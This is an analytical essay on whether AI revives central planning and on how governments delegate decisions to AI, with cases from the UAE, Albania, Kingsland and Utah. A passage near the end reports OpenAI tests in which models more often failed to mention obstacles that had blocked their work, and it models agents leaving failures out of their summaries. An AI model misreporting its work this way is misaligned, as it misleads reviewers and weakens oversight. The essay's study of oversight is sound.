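Hayek's argument was more about knowledge than arithmetic, so the newer debate is about whether AI can collect what people on the spot know. Acemoglu (2023) suggested that AI may have fundamentally changed the terms of Hayek's critique. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) models how it might do so.

They describe a company with a headquarters and local managers, such as a chain of cafés. If only the manager can know the neighbourhood's tastes, the manager should control the café, because someone who owns the results has more reason to learn those tastes. AI changes this because it can turn more of the manager's knowledge into data that headquarters can use, and it lets headquarters process data from more cafés at once.

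In the model, central control is certain to be better when

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

Here *N* is the number of cafés and *K* is the number headquarters can handle. Central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by *λ*, and *α* is the share of that value the manager could obtain alone. If there are 100 cafés, headquarters can handle only 20 and *α* is 0.2, coordination must make effort about six times as valuable. If AI lets headquarters handle all 100, coordination only has to make effort about 1.2 times as valuable.

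The example shows why processing capacity matters so much, but the model leaves out two of the planner's hardest problems. It assumes that once knowledge can be transferred, headquarters has it and nobody can send a false version. It also assumes that the company has an agreed measure of success. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb questions whether a model of companies supports conclusions about command economies.

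Goldfarb also argues that AI could have the opposite effect. Headquarters has hard-won knowledge too, such as how to run marketing and supply chains, and AI could give it to a local restaurant owner, who would then no longer need the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept this possibility but expect coordination to favour the centre. They also discuss three other things that could keep control local: rare situations, communication delays and laws that require human decisions. They reply to the argument from rare situations partly by saying that it conflicts with their premise that AI can do all human cognitive work. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) gave a similar answer in workshop slides, which list OpenAI among Hitzig's affiliations.

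Their historical evidence is mostly about retailing. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to tell shops when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart connected its stores by satellite from 1987 and later decided centrally what each would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. These examples show that companies can centralise a great deal of local knowledge. But the examples predate modern AI, and a rising market share doesn't show how much freedom a company gives its managers. In 2025, Anthropic let a language model run a small shop, and the shop lost money.

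AI weakens Hayek's argument where the knowledge already exists and people have no reason to hide it. For example, a retailer no longer needs a shopkeeper to report surplus stock. AI helps less with what nobody yet knows, such as whether customers will want a product that doesn't exist. Managers can also use AI, perhaps to explain poor results more convincingly, and companies that react faster will give planners more changes to track. In Ashby's terms, AI may increase the variety of disturbances as well as the variety of responses.

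### Plans for a new Cybersyn

Some writers want to connect modern AI directly to a planning system. *A machine-learning software-systems approach to capture social, regulatory, governance, and climate problems* (Tucker, 2020) proposes an "enhanced CyberSyn" that would advise governments on everything from regulation to diplomacy. It would combine a statistical method like Cyberstride's with counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened under another policy. Tucker reports no test of the design. The telex network, rather than Cyberstride, helped Allende's government in late 1972, which undermines the main historical argument for the design, that Cyberstride successfully managed affairs of state at that time.

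Buchner (2026), in *Critical Mathematical Economics and Progressive Computer Science*, suggests a better possible source of data: the digital product passports that the European Union is developing to record a product's origin, materials and environmental impact. Buchner suggests using them with AI to study material flows and plan a more ecological European economy. This is still only a proposal. Passports could fill in much of an input–output table, but they would not show what else a factory could have made or how much anyone wanted the product.

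### A planner that won every time

A simulation can at least compare a planner with a market under the same conditions. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) examines a program that tries to do this. The program generates artificial economies, each with 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms, and runs three systems in each one.

The planner works from demand figures with an average error of about 3 per cent, calculates the output each sector needs, and gives priority to essential goods. In the market, prices rise when demand exceeds supply, and firms respond to them over ten rounds. An enhanced market has smoother prices and a larger reserve supply. A separate part of the program then scores each system by adding up eleven kinds of loss, including shortages, inequality, corruption, pollution and violations of rights, so a lower score is better.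 It repeats the sum with 25 sets of weights because people disagree about what matters most.

| | Planner | Market | Enhanced market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss, ten training economies | 0.1018 | 0.3072 | 0.2679 |
| Mean loss, five test economies | 0.1100 | 0.3127 | 0.2697 |
| Mean loss, 100 extra economies | 0.1332 | 0.3326 | 0.2870 |
| Essential demand unmet in a fuel shock | 8% | 78% | 67% |

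The planner beat the enhanced market in every economy and with every set of weights. The program also varied ten kinds of trouble, such as cyberattacks, corruption and bad data, to search for conditions in which the planner would not beat the enhanced market. It found none, but each search took only 18 steps. The closest case was a shortage of capacity, where the planner's loss with one set of weights was 96 per cent of the enhanced market's.

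Fernández Salguero treats this perfect record as a reason for suspicion, and lists serious flaws in the comparison. Only the planner uses the production network, the table of what each sector needs from the others. Market firms neither buy inputs nor pass orders on to suppliers. The program also assigns its 140 firms to sectors at random and never lets a firm enter an empty one. In a representative economy, 61 of the 150 sectors, or 40.7 per cent, had no firm at all. That is close to what chance predicts:

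150 × (149/150)^140 ≈ 59.

Empty sectors probably explain only part of the market's defeat. If they were as common among essential goods as elsewhere, they could account for at most about 41 of the market's 78 percentage points of unmet demand in the fuel shock. The firms that did exist must also have produced far too little. The planner was therefore compared with a market that barely worked, and running another hundred economies from the same program could not reveal that problem.

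The scoring also favoured the planner. The program fixes the planner's rights violations at zero, so a planner that spied on every household would still get a perfect score for rights. It also compares a sector's total output with what final users want, without subtracting what other sectors use. In the earlier example of steel and coal, the country needs 100 tonnes of steel to have 90 left for final users. If a broken furnace cut output to 90 tonnes, the program would record no shortage, even though the coal mines still needed steel.

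A test of honesty was also easy to pass. Participants who exaggerated their needs did worse than those who told the truth, and the program caught 91 per cent of the exaggerations. But it relied on heavy penalties and an independent signal of each person's true need that nobody could corrupt, and Soviet investigators of the cotton fraud had no such signal.

Fernández Salguero concludes that the program does not show that planning is superior, and that computation is not the main obstacle to planning. The second conclusion has better support, because the entire run took less than seven seconds. A separate calculation for 2,600 sectors took less than a hundredth of a second, though it included only the input–output equations.

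### Taxes for simulated citizens

Researchers can test a planner that learns against simulated citizens who also learn. Stephan Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce did this with the AI Economist, introduced in 2020. Simulated people gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for income, while a simulated government set tax rates and shared out the revenue. The citizens learned by trial and error to improve their own well-being, and the government learned to raise the product of equality and total output. The tax rates it learned scored 16 per cent higher on this measure than rates set by a standard formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez.

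The simulated citizens learned to avoid tax, for example by alternating between high and low incomes. If the tax is 40 per cent on the first 100 coins each year and 10 per cent on the rest, someone who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 80 coins in total. Someone who earns 200 in one year and nothing in the next pays only 50. Nobody had programmed this trick, so simulations like these could help a government find loopholes before passing a law.

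The researchers also took a tax policy that had learned from simulated people and tried it in a simplified game with human players. It did about as well as Saez's formula on equality and output, so the 16 per cent advantage did not carry over, but the policy did better on a measure that gives more weight to people with low incomes.

Newer systems use language models to simulate citizens. In the LLM Economist (2025), Seth Karten and colleagues gave up to a hundred simulated workers backgrounds based on American census statistics and let each decide how much to work. Another language model proposed tax rates, some of which increased the simulated workers' welfare compared with Saez's solutions. These workers can give reasons in ordinary language, which makes them seem more realistic. But matching the census on age and income does not show that they would respond to a tax as real people do.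 They may also repeat what they learned about past policies from their training text, which is the problem Lucas identified in economic models.

Failure in a simulation can be more informative than success. If a plan collapses even when everyone cooperates, as in Samothrakis's village, its designers can learn from the failure before anyone gets hurt. A plan that succeeds may do so only because the simulation left something out, as Forrester's demolition policy did when his model counted derelict flats as homes.

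Fernández Salguero recommends a harder test based on a real event, such as a fuel crisis. Researchers would give the planner only the data available beforehand, then compare its predictions with the shortages, queues and prices that followed. This would be much better evidence than a test on another invented economy. But the managers in that data were not reporting to the planner, so the test could not show whether they would have told it the truth. To find that out, a government would have to run a small trial with real managers whose targets depended on what they reported.

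## AI in city and state decisions, 2025–2026

Few governments have waited for trials of this kind before adopting AI. Several have announced plans for agentic AI, which uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks on its own, and many officials already use chatbots for everyday drafting. The announced plans are much more ambitious than the systems that outsiders can see working.

| System | Degree of delegation | Status in early December 2026 |
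|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates' plan for half of federal operations | Decide, according to the announcement | Due in 2028; a few agents reportedly running |
| The Emirates' Cabinet AI Adviser | Recommend | Cabinet approved its use in September |
| The Emirates' public assistant, mira | Prepare and process requests for services | First services due in March 2027 |
| Albania's AI "minister", Diella | Planned role in awarding contracts | Presents policy in videos |
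| ChatGPT in Kingsland, Georgia | Recommend, though it often settled the details | Manager used it from 2023 |
| Acne prescribing in Utah | Decide, within a short list of treatments | Pilot began in October |

### Half of the Emirates' federal operations

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the Emirates' prime minister, announced the most ambitious plan in April 2026. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, half of the government's sectors and services would move to agentic AI within two years "for autonomous execution and decision-making". By August an official had stated a more cautious principle, "Human leads, AI enables", quoted in ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). The two phrases describe different degrees of delegation, and an agency could cite either.

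The systems described so far mostly advise or assist. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) describes 32 AI assistants that assess policies and legislation and make recommendations to ministers. The public assistant, mira, will prepare people's documents and deal with several agencies for them in their own language. This could help residents who don't know which office they need, but *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027* (Saseendran, 2026) reports that the government aims to cover all services only by the end of 2027. The newsletter Middle East AI News mentions four operational agents in May and 90-day sprints in which 50 federal bodies were to build their own.

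It will be hard to tell whether the government has reached 50 per cent. Imagine an agency with ten services, one of which receives 910,000 requests a year while the other nine receive 10,000 each. If the agency converts the busy service and four others, agents will handle 95 per cent of requests, but if it converts five of the smaller ones, they will handle 5 per cent. In either case, the agency will have converted half of its services. An agent that drafts a letter for an official to sign might also count the same as one that refuses a permit.

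*UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) lists other targets in the strategy that the Cabinet approved in November. Operations should take at most half as long, and the quality and accuracy of the government's work should improve by 90 per cent. An office that already gets 95 of every 100 cases right can't become 90 per cent more accurate, though it could cut its errors by 90 per cent, from five in 100 to one in 200. Somebody would have to find and count the errors first.

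The government will assess ministers partly on how fast they adopt the technology, so they have a strong reason to care about the share of operations converted. That share becomes a plan indicator, like tonnes of nails. An office that tests an agent, finds it unreliable and drops it may have served the public well, but it will look slow. *UAE government bodies target 75% AI agent deployment*, in Middle East AI News, reports that two government bodies have already raised their own target to 75 per cent. They also set up awards for staff whose agents have a measurable effect, which is a better thing to reward than speed if the effect is on the public. The government has promised to assess performance continuously as it introduces the agents, which would help if the assessors can stop a rollout without damaging a minister's rating.

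### Albania's AI minister

Diella began as a chatbot that Albania's National Agency for Information Society built with Microsoft and OpenAI technology, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). In September 2025 the government gave it the rank of minister, with the task of fighting corruption in public contracts.

A year later Diella still had no visible part in choosing who won public tenders. Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026) reports that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said on 7 October 2026 that the use of AI in procurement would begin that autumn. An undated government statement, Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* (2026), gives autumn of the following year as the target. 24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026)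 reports that Diella presented a new model of centralised purchasing in a video message in November, but this was a spokesperson's job and involved no delegation.

ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that investigators were looking into alleged bid-rigging at the agency that built Diella. The investigation is not proof, and nobody has suggested that the software rigged anything. But the allegation points to a weakness in using AI to award contracts, which is that officials can still rig the rules it applies. For example, an official who wants a particular firm to win a road contract could require bidders to own a machine that only that firm has. Even an incorruptible AI would choose that firm every time if it scored the bids by the published rules. To prevent this, the AI or somebody else would need the authority to question the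 rules.

According to public records obtained by a radio station, an employee in Bellingham, Washington, allegedly used ChatGPT to help "ensure" that a preferred applicant got a city contract. The city has ordered an independent investigation (My Bellingham Now's *New details emerge following City of Bellingham's use of AI*). If the allegation is true, this was ordinary political capture, with the chatbot speeding up the writing. But the chatbot also left a written record, which a private conversation would not have done.

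### Kingsland's 1,974 sessions

Records of officials' AI use are the best evidence of how they come to rely on it. The journalist Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 requests for such records to more than 120 American local governments. Some refused and a handful sent screenshots, but Lee Spell, the manager of Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people, handed over his entire ChatGPT history. Hsieh's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (Transformer, 2026) describes the history's 1,974 sessions, from November 2023 to September 2026.

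According to *Vers des municipalités pilotées à l'IA ?* (Guillaud, 2026), Spell at first used the chatbot a few times a week, mainly to revise emails. By the spring of 2025 he was using it several times almost every working day, and its drafts had begun to set rules on zoning exceptions, employees' benefits and even the city manager's own powers.

The chatbot's offers to do more seem to have contributed. From April 2025, more than half of its replies to Spell ended by suggesting a specific next step. That October he asked for a draft ordinance on backflow, which is water running the wrong way through pipes. ChatGPT produced one and offered to turn it into a fully formatted ordinance, and Spell accepted 40 seconds later. It then suggested a second resolution setting fees and inspection deadlines, along with a guide for staff and customers, which he also accepted. The session lasted about three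 minutes, and the city adopted the result almost word for word.

Spell told Hsieh that he and his staff review every ordinance, that AI is not running the city, and that the city uses a draft as written if it needs no changes. An unchanged draft doesn't prove that nobody read it, but when Hsieh asked what some terms in another resolution referred to, Spell replied that he would have to ask GPT where they came from. AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026) reports that an anti-discrimination policy passed four days after a single prompt, with only the contact details changed. It also reports that nobody told the council before its votes that AI had written the texts.

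The ordinance that caused the most trouble was about data centres. In December 2025 Spell gave ChatGPT regulations proposed in another Georgia county and asked for a version for Kingsland. The council passed it 3–0, and one member praised whoever had put it together. Eleven days later a businessman applied to rezone nearly 280 hectares for an industrial park that could include data centres, and residents began asking questions. *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (Downing, 2026) reports that the ordinance relied on a zoning district the city does not have. *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Spell also failed to hold a public hearing required by state law, and that he asked the chatbot to reword an email so that it didn't sound as if the city had broken the law. The council later rescinded the ordinance.

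Skipping the hearing was Spell's mistake, and officials made such mistakes long before chatbots. It mattered more than usual here because someone who knew the zoning map could have noticed the error at a hearing.

Without ChatGPT, Spell would probably have adapted the other county's rules by hand, as small cities often do, and he could have introduced errors then too. But if a copied rule looks odd, the manager can ask the county why it is there, whereas nobody can explain a number that a chatbot supplied to fill a gap. Kingsland's water superintendent did not recognise one of the water fees ChatGPT had written and called another a mistake.

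### One archive and eleven interviews

Kingsland's archive shows in detail how a busy official can hand over a series of small choices without deciding to delegate, but not how common this is. Spell was unusually open, and managers who refused Hsieh's request may rely on AI more than Spell does or hardly at all. The logs also omit whatever happened away from the screen, such as a lawyer reading a printed draft.

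Staff in Everett, Washington, uploaded a draft ordinance on tenant protections and asked ChatGPT what policy questions the city should consider, according to OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025). This leaves more of the decision with the staff than asking for a finished law, though they may not raise questions that the chatbot leaves out. In a Gallup survey that Transformer cites, more than 40 per cent of American public employees used AI at work in 2025. The survey covers far more people than the logs but doesn't distinguish writing laws from correcting punctuation.

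Interviews can uncover reasons that chat logs leave out. The researcher Jieutsa interviewed eleven Quebec city managers, enough to find different uses of AI and different worries about it, but too few to measure how common each one is. If three of eleven randomly chosen managers described the same habit, the true share among all managers could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 61 per cent. Interviews are also a poor way to detect gradual reliance on AI, because people may not notice it in themselves. If Hsieh had only interviewed Spell, Spell would have told him that every ordinance gets a human review.

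A more informative study would follow a few dozen cities for several years and record how often officials change or reject a draft. If they do so less often while the number of errors in the drafts stays the same, they are checking less. If errors also fall, officials may be making fewer changes because the drafts have improved.

### Guidance and Utah's prescribing pilot

International guidance calls for people to stay responsible but leaves most of the practical questions open. The AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, were revised in 2024 and call for ways to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. In 2021 UNESCO, the UN agency for education and culture, adopted a recommendation that people may hand over control in limited contexts but remain accountable, and that life-and-death decisions should generally not go to AI. In November 2026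 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to agree on a global framework with independent oversight within a year.

AI agents make this guidance harder to apply. In the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), a working group of officials explains that a person sets an agent's goal and limits instead of directing each step. The members, giving their own views, think the technology is developing faster than the arrangements for governing it.

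On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The pilot has one of the few safeguards that specify numbers. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out, reviews the decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

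The stages provide different amounts of evidence. Suppose one prescription in 200 is seriously wrong, each patient gets one prescription, and the physicians recognise every error they see. There is a 61 per cent chance that the first 100 prescriptions contain no serious errors, so a perfect first stage would not show that the system is safe. By the 500th patient, the chance of seeing none falls to 8 per cent. The thresholds are therefore reasonable for finding errors that happen once in a hundred or two hundred cases, but much too low for errors that happen once in ten thousand.

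This may be acceptable for acne, because the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. That limit protects patients even when the reviewers miss something. A system that could cut off a family's income would need either many more reviewed cases or a similarly firm limit, such as a rule that it may approve benefits but never stop them.

### Time, information and authority to say no

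Utah's physicians can stop a prescription during the first stage because it cannot go out without their approval. Reviewers of larger systems often have less time per case. Suppose an agency's AI makes 1,000 decisions a day, a proper check of each takes 20 minutes, and the agency has five reviewers who each work seven hours a day. The reviewers would have about two minutes per case.

| Approach | Cases checked | Share of errors noticed in those cases | Errors found per day | Apparent error rate |
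|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skim everything | 1,000 | 10% | 2 | 0.2% |
| Check a random sample properly | 105 | 90% | about 2 | 1.8% |

Both approaches catch about two errors a day. But the agency that skims everything will believe its system is ten times better than it is, while the one that samples will know roughly how bad its system is and can look for the cause. Requiring a human to review every decision could therefore make oversight worse unless the agency hires more people. Sampling also has a serious drawback, because most people whose cases are wrong get no protection until the agency fixes the fault. The best compromise is probably to check the most harmful decisions fully and sample the rest.

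Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the system they are reviewing. Kingsland's council had full authority to reject the data-centre ordinance, but didn't know that a chatbot had written it or that one of the zoning districts in it might not exist. Sometimes reviewers lack authority instead. Australian tribunal members could cancel a Robodebt debt but not the rule behind it. In the Emirates, an official with the time and evidence to reject an AI agent may still hesitate, because the minister's rating depends partly on adopting it quickly.

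### From fixed formulas to agents

A fixed formula is easy to criticise once somebody can see it, and a single worked example was enough with Robodebt. An AI agent may be given little more instruction than to assess the claim fairly, and it may take different steps in two nearly identical cases. Finding out how it treats people then requires testing it on many cases, and again after the supplier updates the model.

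Agents can also avoid some obvious errors that formulas produce. An agent could read a payslip, notice that someone's job had ended in June and ask about it. In Ashby's terms, an agent has more responses available than a formula, which is an important reason to want one. But the same flexibility lets it improvise when something is missing, and the person reading the result may not find out that it did.

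In November 2026, OpenAI published test results relevant to this risk. Its new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Such omissions would mislead a reviewer. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made them much less common. The tests did not involve government work, and two tests are not enough to establish a general trend.

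Suppose an agent handles benefit claims in 20 steps, and each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time. At least one step will fail in about 18 per cent of claims. If the agent reports every failure, staff can finish those claims by hand. If it leaves out one failure in ten, nearly 2 per cent of all claims will look complete when they are not, and a reviewer who reads only the agent's summary will have no reason to suspect them. An agency can reduce this danger by keeping a separate automatic log of which files the agent opened and comparing it with the summary, although the log won't show whether the agent understood what it read.

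### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument about gradual reliance to economies, cultures and states, which it says serve people partly because they need them. A government needs workers to tax, officials to carry out its orders and soldiers to obey them, and all of these people can refuse. As AI takes over their work, refusal matters less. Each replacement may be sensible by itself, and companies and countries that hold back fall behind their competitors. The changes also reinforce one another, since a state that collects its revenue from automated companies has less reason to listen to voters and more reason to listen to those companies. People could eventually lose their influence permanently, even if no AI rebels and nobody intends it.

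Transformer cites this argument in its account of Kingsland, which fits it only in part. Spell did hand over more as the tool became more convenient, and nobody planned it. But residents objected, the council rescinded the ordinance, and Spell still has to answer for it. The case supports the first step of the argument but offers little evidence about the later ones, which concern whole societies whose institutions no longer depend on human work.

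The premise that influence depends on usefulness is open to doubt. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they have great political power in most democracies because they vote. Defenders of the argument can answer that the officials who count the votes and pay the pensions are people with parents, and that pensioners might have less power if machines did those jobs. Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a rough test. Many of their governments largely ignore their citizens, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government no longer depends on its citizens economically, at least if the institutions came first.

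AI could also help citizens check government decisions. A Kingsland resident could have pasted the data-centre ordinance into the same free chatbot and asked whether the city had the zoning district the ordinance mentioned. That would help only if residents could see the draft in time and the council had to respond.

The most common reassurance, that slow change leaves time to correct mistakes, holds only as long as somebody still has the skill to recognise them. If a planning office stops writing ordinances for ten years, its staff may no longer be able to judge a draft, and the city could not easily go back. Offices could guard against this by writing some ordinances without AI each year, as pilots practise landing by hand. The argument is plausible enough to justify that modest extra work, though nobody has yet shown that the whole chain of events is likely.

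### The dispute over human control

In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies publicly debated whether people should ever hand decisions to AI far more capable than themselves. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do this and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, both argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. All three companies compete for the same customers, which is a reason to judge the arguments separately from the people making them.

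Amodei told critics it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

The argument for giving AI some decisions is that people make them badly. If an AI made half as many fatal errors as doctors did, patients would die unnecessarily under a rule that doctors must always decide. Opponents argue that nobody can yet check whether a very capable system will keep pursuing what people want, and that a society that has given up its own ability to decide may be unable to take the power back. These arguments conflict less than the headlines did, because a hospital can test an AI on one kind of decision, compare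 it with doctors and withdraw it if it does worse, while nobody can run such a trial on a national government.

Amodei's distinction is useful in extreme cases but unclear in the cases between them, which make up most of public administration. Deciding one building permit is a task, but an AI that decides every permit in a city, and decides for itself what "in keeping with the neighbourhood" means, is making planning policy. When ChatGPT wrote Kingsland's fee schedule, it was only completing a task, but residents would have had to pay the fees.

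On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to accept that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight, independent checks, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and beneficial uses. Burnham has indicated that these international principles should come before a British law on AI.

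The compact's effect will depend on how it defines control. If a human vote or signature is enough, Kingsland's data-centre ordinance would have complied. A stricter version could require governments to disclose when AI has drafted a rule, and to name an official who can explain each provision and has the power to withdraw it.
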